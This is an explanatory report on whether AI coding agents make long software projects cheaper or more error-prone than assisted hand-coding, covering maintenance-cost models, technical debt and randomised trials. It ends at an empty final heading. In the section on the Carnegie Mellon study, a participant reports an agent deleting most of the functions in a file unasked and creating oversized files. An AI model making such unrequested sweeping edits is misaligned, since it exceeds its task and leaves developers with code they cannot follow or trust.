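# Do AI coding agents make long software projects cheaper or more error-prone than assisted hand-coding?

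## What is being compared and how cost and error are measured

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading a codebase, editing files, and running commands and tests until it marks the task as complete. The program that gives the model its tools, files and instructions is called a harness; Claude Code and Codex are examples. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates coding agents to 2025, after two earlier generations of tools, autocomplete (2021 to 2023) and chat assistants (2023 to 2024). In assisted hand-coding, a person writes the code and makes the decisions, with suggestions from these earlier tools.

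Suppose a team of six sells appointment software to dental clinics and expects to keep selling it for ten years. Clinics ask for new features, privacy rules change, and phone companies alter how they accept text messages. The team has to choose between having agents write the code and writing it themselves with AI help. Timing both methods would nearly settle the choice for a single afternoon's work, but not for ten years of work, because each change builds on all the earlier ones and hasty work in the first year can slow the team down in the fifth.

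### One change, three ways of working

The software texts every patient the day before an appointment. One clinic wants two days' notice, and the team agrees to let each clinic choose. The change is small, perhaps forty lines.

In assisted hand-coding, a developer finds and reads the code that sends the reminders, then decides where the new setting belongs. Autocomplete fills in some lines as she types, and she asks a chat assistant about an unfamiliar database call. She adds tests, small programs that each check one behaviour (for instance, that a clinic with the two-day setting gets its messages two days ahead), and runs all the tests. Then she records her edits as a commit, the unit in which a codebase keeps its history, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits into the team's shared code. A colleague reads it, asks for a clearer name and merges it, so two people now understand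 the change.

With a supervised agent, the developer types the request into a harness. The agent searches the codebase, proposes a plan and starts editing. When it puts the setting in a new file, she tells it to keep the setting with the clinic's other preferences. It runs the tests, fixes the failures and runs the tests again. She looks over the edits before the commit, and a colleague reviews the pull request as before. She has typed a few sentences and made most of the same decisions, though the agent may have made some she didn't notice.

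With a delegated agent, a person assigns the request and turns to other work. The agent works in its own copy of the codebase, writes the code and tests, and opens the pull request. The reviewer is the first person to see any of the code, and may have several other pull requests waiting. Some teams also remove human review. *Collaborator or Assistant* (2026), which sorts pull requests by who initiated and who approved them, includes merges authorised by automation.

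*Agentic Education* (2026) describes the move from completion tools to agents as a shift in the developer's role from driver to reviewer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers that separates autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents.

Data on which tool people had installed don't show whether the developer or the tool made the decisions, because one developer can use the same tool in all three ways on the same day. Papers also classify the same tool differently. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (January 2026) groups the code editor Cursor with the assistants, while *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (May 2026) lists it as an agent. Either label is defensible, since Cursor started with chat-based help and grew into a full agentic environment, as *Agentic Education*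 notes. GitHub Copilot, the best-known autocomplete tool, has also gained an agent mode.

### After the merge

A week later, patients who cancelled their appointments start to get reminders. The old code looked up the next day's appointments each evening. The new code schedules each reminder at the time of booking, and a cancellation no longer stops it. This is a regression, meaning that a later change has broken behaviour that used to work. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for maintaining code over many rounds, uses a narrower definition that can be counted automatically: a change that makes a previously passing test fail. If nobody had written a test for cancellations, that count would miss the clinics' bug.

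The team can revert the change by adding a commit that undoes it, or repair the code in place. Either way, the hours are rework, meaning time spent correcting work the team had already accepted. The rewritten lines also add to churn, the amount of recently written code that changes again within a set period, such as two weeks.

Every test passes, but the text-message sender and the e-mail sender each have their own copy of the new rule. When the team adds phone app notifications eight months later, whoever does the work must find both copies, work out why there are two, and keep three copies consistent from then on. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-draft code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if a rewrite soon pays it back, and time spent on not-quite-right code is the interest. Programmers now use "technical debt" for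 the extra future work created by a change that meets today's need.

This sort of debt is invisible when the code is merged. Chen and colleagues point out that a brittle, hard-coded fix and a clean one may pass the same tests, and that the difference shows only when the code has to change again. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, proposes cost of change as the measure that captures most of this debt. It applies to every modification. When it is low, hard changes take time but remain possible, and when it is high, even simple ones can take weeks. Whether early savings outweigh a higher cost of change depends on how many changes are still to come.

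Shore, a consultant and former vice president of engineering, also reports wide agreement, among people Shore has talked to, that heavy use of AI produces code humans have trouble understanding. They disagree about whether this matters if AI will also do the maintenance. Much of the traditional concern about tidy structure would no longer apply if agents can work cheaply in code that no person understands, but it would still apply if tangled code makes agents slow down and break things, as it does people. In September 2026, Shore concluded that opinions were strong and evidence was scarce.

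### How much of the cost comes later

Maintenance means all work on software after its first version, including new features. Textbooks usually estimate that it takes 60 to 80% of a project's lifetime cost, but this range is poorly sourced. *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution*, a university course page, attributes it to unnamed "industry data". Chen and colleagues attribute it to the 1995 edition of a book by Frederick Brooks, but the original 1975 edition, *The Mythical Man-Month*, has a lower estimate, that maintaining a widely used program typically costs 40% or more of what it cost to develop. At exactly 40%, maintenance would be 29% of the combined cost. Glass (2001), in the magazine column *Frequently Forgotten Fundamental Facts about Software Engineering*, states as fact a range of 40 to 80%, with an average of 60%, but cites no data.

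The folklore about maintenance costs has older surveys behind it. *Software Maintenance Costs* (Koskinen, 2015) tabulates eight estimates of maintenance's share from 1979 to 2000, which range from just over half to more than 90%. They measure different things. Three are shares of total software costs, three are shares of an information-systems budget, and two are shares of staff time or effort, one of them across 487 organisations.

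The Shape of Code blog post *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017) rejects the rule. Using data on IBM mainframe applications, it calculates that maintenance costs on average 0.81 times as much as development, or about 45% of the total. Most applications have short lives but a few last for decades, so the applications in maintenance at any given moment are mainly the survivors. Of those, 79% have a ratio above one and 51% have a ratio above five. The analysis assumes the same maintenance cost every year, which its author concedes is a weak point.

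For a project that does run for years, though, the high figures from surviving products are the relevant ones. But nobody knows at the start which products will survive. Money spent on careful structure is wasted if the product closes after a year, so a team that lets agents write code quickly and deals with structure later may be making a sensible bet.

Glass attributes about 60% of maintenance cost to enhancement and about 17% to error correction, so most maintenance is adding to existing software. He estimates that understanding the existing product takes roughly 30% of maintenance time, while the figure is about half in two 1980s studies that Koskinen lists. An agent does that reading quickly, but the tokens cost money. A person who has left the writing to agents may still have to read the code during a review or an outage.

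All this matters more because later changes to a program usually cost more than early ones, as Meir Lehman, who studied IBM's programming process from the late 1960s, concluded. *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* sets out his eight "laws" for programs that do a job in the real world. Under three of them, such a program becomes less satisfactory unless it keeps adapting, grows more complex unless somebody works to maintain or reduce its complexity, and declines in quality in its users' eyes unless its owners rigorously maintain it. Lehman's 1980 paper *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* had already recommended making the unit cost of change low at the start, limiting its growth, and judging a program by its total lifetime cost.

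Brooks writes that a fix has a 20 to 50% chance of introducing another defect, partly because a small local fault often has effects across the system and partly because the person making the repair usually didn't write the code. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the codebase is in much the same position as that person.

The evidence for Lehman's laws is too weak to justify the word "law". Lehman admits that even the best case had only some twenty data points and that intuition played a part in choosing the term. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, covering 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program. The other six, including rising complexity and declining quality, failed for some programs or depended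 on the definition used. Software therefore keeps changing and growing, and decay is a common risk that upkeep can hold off. Lehman's law of complexity allows for this, since it predicts rising complexity unless someone works to prevent it. That condition matters most for agents, because it is an open question whether anybody, human or machine, still does the upkeep.

### Counting cost and error

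No single number covers either side of the comparison. These are the measures that researchers and companies use most.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost: people's time | Hours that developers spend on a task | Hours blur when one person runs several agents at once |
| Cost: tokens | The provider's charge for the units of text that a model reads and writes | The bill also moves with the model, the harness and people's habits |
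| Cost: review | Time and comments between pull request and merge | Waiting looks like work, and a careless approval looks efficient |
| Cost: later changes | Rework, churn, and the share of effort that goes into fixes | Planned revision looks the same as repair |
| Cost: failures | Outages and the effort of recovering from them | Failures are rare, so one bad week can swamp a year |
| Error: failed tests | Tests that the new code does not pass, regressions included | Anything that no test covers |
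| Error: reverts | Changes that a team undoes | Bugs that the team repairs with a further change |
| Error: defects after release | Faults that users report | Faults that nobody reports; popular products collect more reports |
| Error: static-analysis warnings | Suspicious patterns that a program finds without running the code | Wrong behaviour in tidy code |

Most of the research measures errors by failed tests because they are easy to count, but tests miss many errors. Glass estimates that when programmers believe they have tested software thoroughly, they have often run only 55 to 60% of its logic paths, and that even running every path could detect only about a quarter of errors. The rest come from missing logic or unusual combinations of steps.

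Static analysis has a different weakness. Two measures can give opposite results for the same code. When Chen and colleagues compared AI-written solutions with human code for the same tasks, 15 of 20 models did better on Pylint, which checks surface conventions such as line length and naming. But all 20 did worse on a maintainability index that includes cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. Reporting only the Pylint score would have made agents appear to improve the code. Newer benchmarks add scores for erosion and verbosity to measure structure more directly.

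The cost measure Shore trusts most is the share of a team's effort that goes into things customers would pay for, as opposed to bug fixes, incidents and manual releases. It reflects the effects of bad structure wherever they come from, but in Shore's experience trends took three to six months to appear and a year to become reliable. So a company that adopts agents in January and checks its figures in March will learn about speed but almost nothing about maintenance.

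What cost is divided by can also change the answer. Cost per commit makes any tool that produces many commits look cheaper, and Demirer and colleagues find that large gains in commits shrink to much smaller gains in releases.

### Which comparison, and when

Many studies compare developers who are allowed to use AI with developers who are not. This shows whether AI helps, but not whether an agent does better than a person using autocomplete and a chat window. To judge that from these studies, a reader has to compare an estimate for agents with a separate one for assisted coding, and the two usually come from different developers, tasks and months.

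The no-AI group is also getting hard to fill. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in February that more and more developers were declining to join its study because they did not want to work without AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it thinks affected who took part. It thinks the refusals probably lower its estimate of the speedup, since the developers who decline are likely to be those who gain most from AI. It also considers its time records unreliable for participants who work in the new way, running several agents at once.

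A study's date matters as much as its design. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that several 2023 programs, including AutoGPT, already had the mechanics of an agent, but the best model then resolved only 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test built from real GitHub issues. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, though it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. In Chen and colleagues' tests of models from eight providers, each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones. Results from early 2025 therefore describe tools that few teams would choose in late 2026, and their age alone may make them understate how well agents now perform.

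Evidence is especially limited for long projects. If agents of the current kind date from 2025, nobody can yet have three years of maintenance records on code those agents wrote. The longest existing records cover the earliest and weakest agents, and evidence about the tools of late 2026 comes from only weeks or months of use.

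## How the cost of a project adds up over many changes

Because there are no long-term records, people who disagree about agents on long projects argue from models of how costs build up. Shore's model is a useful place to start because it puts numbers on the general worry about messy code.

### Maintenance as a tax

In Shore's *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, maintenance means bug fixes, clean-up and dependency upgrades, but not new features. Shore assumes that each month of writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. A new team spends nearly all its time on features, but maintenance grows with the code. In Shore's spreadsheet, it takes more than half of the team's time after 31 months and almost all of it after ten years. If the code needs half as much maintenance, the team reaches the halfway point after 68 months,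 and if it needs twice as much, after 10 months.

Shore then adds an agent in month 36 that doubles the output of code. If each piece of code also takes twice as much work to maintain, the maintenance load from new code quadruples. The team falls back to its old productivity within five months and soon drops below where it would have been without the agent. If the code is as easy to maintain as before, the gain lasts 19 months. To keep the gain permanently, the team needs code that takes half as much work to maintain, so that twice the code creates the same load. If the team later gives up the agent, it loses the extra speed but still has to maintain the extra code.

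In Shore's *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, the cost of one day of work on features drops from $1,678 to $1,059 when a team adopts AI after three years. Nine months later, the cost is back to the baseline, and by month 120 it is $11,992, compared with $6,183 without AI.

The inputs are made up. The 10 and 5 days are what a hypothetical crowd of 50 developers might estimate, and Shore calls the doubled maintenance time an extreme example. Shore also concedes that startup consulting clients slowed down less than the graph shows, perhaps because they left bugs unfixed, hired more people or rewrote the product. The result depends heavily on assuming that the agent speeds up new code but not maintenance. An agent that did both twice as fast would meet Shore's condition, at least while the team kept using it. Shore mentions this possibility but, as of May 2026, had not read of maintenance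 reductions that large.

Shore judges where a real team stands mainly by the share of its effort that customers would pay for. A rough record is enough. When Shore was a vice president, managers asked each team twice a week what it was working on. Shore calls the rest of the effort "muda", a term from Toyota, and splits it into work that a team chooses, such as restructuring code, and work forced on it, such as bugs, incidents and upgrades. A rising share of forced work is the warning sign. Shore cross-checks this against each person's token use and standard delivery figures, such as the time a change takes to reach users and the share of changes that fail. Because all these figures are noisy, Shore supplements them with scenarios like the ones above.

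### A model with two numbers

In a simpler model, the first change to a project takes c hours, and each change makes the next one take longer by a fixed fraction g. A change is a typical piece of work, such as letting clinics choose when reminders go out, and its hours include review and repair. After k changes, the next one takes c(1 + g)^k hours. The first n changes together take c((1 + g)^n − 1)/g hours.

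In this invented example, the first change takes 10 hours with assisted hand-coding and 6 hours with agents, and each later change takes 1% longer than the last with hand-coding and 3% longer with agents. The 27th change takes just under 13 hours with either method, and from the 28th on, agent changes take longer. The agent project is still 64 hours ahead in total at that point, but the totals are equal after about 46 changes, at roughly 580 hours each. After 100 changes, the agent project has taken more than twice as many hours.

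A single change starts to take longer with the agent than with assisted hand-coding after ln(10/6) / ln(1.03/1.01), or about 26, earlier changes. Cutting the agent's starting time further, from 6 hours to 3, delays this point by only 35 changes. However fast the agent is at the start, it eventually becomes slower than assisted hand-coding unless its time per change grows no faster than the assisted time does.

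| Invented scenario (total hours) | 20 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted, 10 hours, 1% growth | 220 | 645 | 1,705 |
| Agent, 6 hours, 3% growth | 161 | 677 | 3,644 |
| Agent, 6 hours, 2% growth | 146 | 507 | 1,873 |
| Agent, 6 hours, 1% growth | 132 | 387 | 1,023 |
| Agent, 3% growth, clean-up after change 50 | 161 | 677 | 1,454 |
| Assisted, 1% growth, clean-up after change 50 | 220 | 645 | 1,389 |

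If agent costs grow by 2% per change instead of 3%, the agent project's total cost overtakes that of assisted hand-coding after about 86 changes instead of 46. At 1%, the agent project stays 40% cheaper however long it runs.

If a project's owners abandon it after 20 changes, growth in the time per change hardly matters. Even at 5% growth per change, the agent's total would be 198 hours, still below 220. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026), which applies the theory of financial options to early-stage software, suggests a way to choose shortcuts in such cases. It separates shortcuts that cause problems only if the product succeeds from those that cause problems regardless. Clumsy structure in a prototype is the first kind, and a shortcut that leaks patients' phone numbers would be the second. The paper predicts that as building gets cheaper, telling the two kinds apart will become the hard part,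 because agents produce shortcuts faster than people sort them.

The clean-up rows assume that 100 hours of work returns the time per change to its starting level. With one clean-up at change 50, the agent project takes fewer hours than an assisted project without a clean-up, but slightly more than an assisted project that also has one. More frequent clean-ups favour the agents. With one every 25 changes, the agent project takes 1,175 hours and the assisted one 1,430. How thorough the clean-up is matters even more than how long it takes. If the single clean-up at change 50 removes only half of the increase in time per change, the agent project takes about 2,600 hours.

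The cost per change can't keep growing at a constant rate forever. At 1% per change, the thousandth change would cost about 20,000 times as much as the first, yet many projects last through thousands of changes. Either the growth levels off or upkeep cancels much of it, so g is best read as the growth that remains after the team's upkeep.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (Herbold, 2026) simulates two-year projects in which the slowdown from technical debt levels off. Each feature adds 2%, 6% or 13% of the maximum debt, and agents working at maximum debt keep 94%, 77% or 60% of their speed, depending on the scenario. With a floor of 60%, an agent change that takes 6 hours at the start could never take more than 10, and agents would beat assisted hand-coding however long the project ran. That floor is probably too high, because it comes from a survey in which developers lost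 an average of 23% of their time to technical debt, and Herbold treats this average, plus or minus one standard deviation, as the worst that debt can do. The simulation also assumes that debt never slows people down, and it compares mixed teams with people who use no agents.

Across 432 simulated scenarios, Herbold finds that teams with highly capable agents are typically cheaper than human-only teams, while weaker agents have no consistent advantage. The largest cost in the simulation is bugs that reach users. Even for a simple web application, Herbold prices one major bug at $25,000 and the tokens to write a feature at a few dollars. Comparing hours alone can therefore leave out the largest cost, and a small difference in error rates could outweigh a large difference in speed.

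### Why growth might be high or low

Those who expect high growth argue that cheap code gets duplicated. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report, describes a developer building grading software who proposed defining the scoring rules in one place. The AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and copies of the rules spread through the code. The copies did no visible harm while the software had only one way of grading, but any change to the rules had to be made in every copy. The report concludes that technical debt had become easy to take on but not to manage. In terms of the model, taking on this debt lowers c but raises g.

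The other worry is "comprehension debt", the gap between the code a team has and the code it understands. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman. A reviewer can find technical debt by inspecting the code, but a gap in understanding stays hidden until a change or an outage exposes it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' writing, adds that people may mistake polished code for code they understand. One of its sources objects that this is an old bad habit that AI amplifies. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that empirical studies of how well developers understand actual software remain rare.

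Poor understanding of the code raises g only if people still have to work in it, but messy code may raise g for agents too. The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* argues that tidy code remains valuable because agents have to read less of it for each change and people have less to check.

Those who expect costs to grow slowly reply that a team can use agents for maintenance. In Applied Cartography's *Just aim the cannon correctly*, Justin Duke, who runs the software company Buttondown, accepts Shore's diagnosis but not the pessimism about current tools. Duke used agents in 2026 mostly to make daily development easier, for instance by trimming dependencies and having agents diagnose problems in the background, and reports benefits out of proportion to the effort. Duke says the damage comes from teams that use agents only to add features, because a feature that takes an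 afternoon rarely gets as much scrutiny as one that takes a week.

Agents may also do clean-up that people have put off. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (2025) reports that most organisations spend less than 20% of their technology budget on reducing technical debt. It also reports that developers often sneak this work in during maintenance because managers rarely approve time for it. An agent that works overnight removes much of that obstacle.

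This side's case holds only if somebody keeps ordering the clean-up, and if the clean-up addresses structural problems as well as untidy functions without breaking anything. Practitioners' experience is mixed. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that teams that no longer understood their code often handed its maintenance back to AI, and rates this response 53.9% effective. It kept the work moving, but it didn't improve the teams' understanding of their code and made them more dependent on AI.

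### Waiting for better models

Some developers argue that teams should take on more technical debt now because later models will repay it cheaply. SingulariTea's *You’re Not Taking On Enough Tech Debt* compares this to the 1990s, when programmers could neglect speed because the next generation of processors would make up for it. Graham, in *Stop worrying about technical debt*, describes running each new frontier model over the company's whole codebase to find problems that older models missed, so that debt lasts only until the next release, often a few months away. Duffield (2026), in *Negative-interest tech debt*, notes that a bad design decision normally gets more expensive to reverse as more code depends on it. He argues that if models improve fast enough, reversing it gets cheaper over time, so the debt has a negative interest rate.

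The premise has held up so far, since newer models have been better at maintenance than older ones in Chen and colleagues' tests. But the team also does extra work on every change it makes while it waits. In the invented example, waiting makes sense early on. After 10 changes, putting off the clean-up for another 10 adds about 24 hours of work compared with working in clean code, far less than the 100 hours the clean-up would take. After 50 changes, the same delay adds about 233 hours, so the team should clean up at once, even if the clean-up would take zero hours with the next model.

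Better models also make tidy code cheaper to change, so teams that avoided debt benefit too. The bet pays off only if the gap in cost between changing messy code and changing tidy code shrinks. Duffield calls it a gamble because nobody knows whether models will improve fast enough to undo the mess that people made in anticipation. Graham concedes that early architectural choices remain a hassle to change, and that neither a person nor an agent can reason about completely tangled code, but claims that most debt is a smaller problem, an imperfect implementation of an idea that may not survive.

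A better model may also be unable to recover the reason for a rule in the code if nobody recorded it. Suppose the dental software never sends texts before nine in the morning because of an unrecorded promise to one clinic. A later model can read the rule but not the promise, and might remove the rule as clutter. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) calls this missing rationale "intent debt" and suggests that AI may reduce technical debt while intent debt and the loss of shared understanding grow. If so, some changes could become riskier even as the code appears to improve.

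### Measurements that would settle it

A company's records can't isolate g, because models, staff and products all change in the same months. A cleaner test gives the same agent the same later change twice, once in code that agents wrote and once in code that people wrote. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agents' success rate on the later changes was 5.6 percentage points lower in code that agents had written. The gap came mainly from earlier tests that the agents had already left failing, and it disappeared where the inherited code passed all of those tests.

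This result suggests that a team could avoid most of the extra cost by keeping old behaviour intact, which supports the optimists. But the tests were hidden from the agents, and a real team can only enforce tests that somebody has written. The projects were also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes leave little time for duplicated rules to become inconsistent.

To measure g, researchers would need to extend the same study design to 50 or 100 changes and record people's hours, tokens and released bugs at each step. This record would also show whether growth compounds, as in the simple model, or levels off, as in Herbold's. Some benchmarks already track the cost per step as agents extend their own code. To test the claim about later models, researchers would need a separate experiment. They would have an older and a newer AI model each clean up the same tangled codebase, then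 compare the cost of the next ten changes.

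## Randomised trials with human developers

Nobody appears to have run such a 50-change experiment with human developers. Several randomised trials followed each developer for less than a day, and METR's best-known trial followed each for a few dozen hours. Others ran for weeks or months, but they tested AI assistants, not agents, and none had a second developer change the resulting code. These trials assign the AI tool to developers or tasks at random because developers who choose agents differ from those who don't. They may be keener, or work on newer and simpler products, and a plain comparison would attribute the effects of these differences to the tool.

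### METR's early-2025 trial

The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025), covers the tools of February to June 2025, so it is now dated. In it, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years.

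Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests, each about two hours of work, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, METR banned all generative AI, including autocomplete. Developers recorded their screens, submitted a pull request, made the changes the reviewer asked for, and reported the hours they spent before and after review.

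The main strength of this design is that tasks are fixed before randomisation, so they are the same whichever group they are assigned to. In studies that count commits or lines of code, an AI tool can raise the count by splitting the work into smaller pieces or writing longer code.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, in a regression that adjusts for how hard the developers expected each task to be. The unadjusted gap was larger, at 34%, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

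The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts who had read a description of the study were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% cut and 54 machine-learning specialists a 38% cut. The developers misjudged the effect of AI even though they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

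Becker and colleagues found a possible reason in 143 hours of screen recordings, which they labelled in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing output, and doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter, but the study couldn't establish that. Developers in this trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. That is a reason to discount surveys, including one from May 2026 in which 349 technical workers put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, a figure that METR itself doubts.

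Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI.
- They knew their code very well, and AI slowed them more on the tasks they knew best.
- The codebases were large and complex.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
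- The tools lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

The evidence pointed against six other causes, including an unfamiliar editor and outdated models, and was unclear for ten more. The trial was too small to test the causes separately, so the list consists of informed guesses. Still, the dental software team will have familiar code, a large codebase and unwritten knowledge in its fifth year. The trial is therefore better evidence about maintaining an old product than about starting a new one, and Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects. Of the five causes, better models most directly fix unreliable output.

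One of the unclear factors, code volume, matters more for maintenance than for speed. Tasks with AI produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour. Pull requests from both conditions looked similar in quality, and developers spent about the same time on them after review. The extra lines might save work overall if they were useful tests, but if they were padding, maintainers will have to read past them for years.

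A single trial can't show what a repeat with other developers would find. The spread between trials can't be estimated from one study, so *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* uses the usual spread from medicine and economics. On those assumptions, the probability that AI slowed developers down on average is between 66% and 79%. Under one set of assumptions, the average effect could be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more, though most of that width comes from the assumed spread. Still, even in 2025, the trial was weaker evidence of a general slowdown than its headline suggested.

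### METR's second trial

In August 2025, METR started a new trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more varied projects, some small and recent. The developers supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. Becker, Rush and colleagues described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026).

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
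|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these data alone don't establish a speedup. The estimate for the returning developers is far from the first trial's, but only 10 of the original 16 took part again, and they were paid a third as much.

METR thinks the later estimates are probably too low, both because some developers refused to take part and because some who joined held back tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Others didn't finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to code by hand, and one finished none of them.

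A trial can miss a large saving from AI if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 2 hours with AI. By hand, eight would also take 2 hours each and the other two would take 20 hours each. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Some of the other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers reported that code quality, documentation and the number of tests sometimes differed between the two conditions, so finishing faster didn't always mean producing equivalent work. They also said they attempted different kinds of tasks once they had agents. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI. Its interviews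 with participants also led it to expect that the true speedup is larger than the measured one.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much selection could matter. The blogger pooled both groups and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% elsewhere. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and resembled the most favourable work in the data, which raised the estimated overall speedup to about 20%.

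This is a rough exercise, as TFD acknowledges, and the one-hour cut-off was chosen partly because it produced larger differences. Still, it shows that more of the same kind of work would not turn 6% into the doubling that some developers report. For that, the withheld tasks would have to include work unlike the submitted tasks, such as a task that shrinks from 20 hours to 2, and reanalysis cannot recover tasks that nobody submitted.

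METR has since tried a design without an AI-free group. Its November pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. If a change of model can matter that much, trials from 2025 are a poor guide to how fast people work with agents in late 2026. But the pilot did not test people working with autocomplete and chat, and it scored only the script's running time, not how easy the code would be to change.

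### An agent against an assistant

Most of these trials compare AI with no AI. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, most closely matches the choice between agents and assisted hand-coding. It recruited 20 people through university mailing lists. All of them used GitHub Copilot regularly, and none had used a coding agent. Most were students, although 60% reported three to five years of professional programming.

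Each participant spent 40 minutes with Copilot, which offered autocomplete and chat, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in random order. Participants analysed data from the web, added a feature to an existing codebase such as the plotting library matplotlib, or fixed a bug in such a codebase, and each did the same type of task with both tools. The researchers picked problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone.

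The 20 participants solved 60% of the tasks with the agent (12 successes) and 25% with Copilot (5 successes), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). Successful participants spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot.

The time result is weaker than it looks. The Copilot average comes from five people, and the agent average comes from a different and larger set of successes. For the agent, the researchers counted only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, when the user was reading its output or writing the next instruction. With the agent's working time included, the total was 27.9 minutes, about the same as with Copilot. A developer benefits from the difference only by doing something useful while the agent works, and some participants said they just sat there.

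Much of the agent's advantage came from routine work such as setup. With Copilot, participants had to install the right version of Python and the required packages themselves, which took one of them about eight of the 40 minutes. The agent did this with almost no prompting. In a project that lasts for years, a developer sets up the environment once and makes hundreds of changes, so this part of the gain would shrink. The agent's help with running and debugging code would recur with every change.

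However, 55% of participants reported understanding Copilot's output better than the agent's, although with so few people that preference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). One participant had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. Another complained that it had created ten files of more than 1,000 lines each. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, a newsletter summary of the study, adds that 75% found the agent less mentally demanding, but 60% would rather keep using Copilot.

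Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, but the participants knew Copilot well and were new to agents, which should have favoured Copilot. The result is decent evidence that an agent lets people finish more unfamiliar tasks in a short session, even with a model from early 2025. Participants did not have to change the code afterwards, so the study did not test how easy it was to maintain.

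A far larger trial may soon provide better estimates. In August 2026, Stanford researchers ran a one-day experiment at a large Indian IT services firm. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (2026), they randomly assigned 6,806 employees and expected about 5,000 to attend. One group worked without AI, one had GitHub Copilot with Anthropic's small model Haiku, and one had Copilot with the larger Sonnet and Opus models as well. Each person had seven hours for 14 tasks in an internal application whose code had never been online, and hidden tests determined the scores.

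The experiment is most realistic in how it presents the tasks. For half of them, participants received a formal specification. For the other half, they received a transcript of an interview with a non-technical colleague, which contained the same requirements in everyday language. The transcripts are much closer to how a client such as a dental clinic would ask for a new feature. The researchers predicted that AI would help less with them.

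No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. The results will show what difference access to stronger and weaker models makes, and for whom. They will not compare agents with assisted hand-coding, because both AI groups used the same product. The researchers also removed every task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the pasted specification, so the scores will describe work that was hard for the models on their own.

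### Passing the code to another developer

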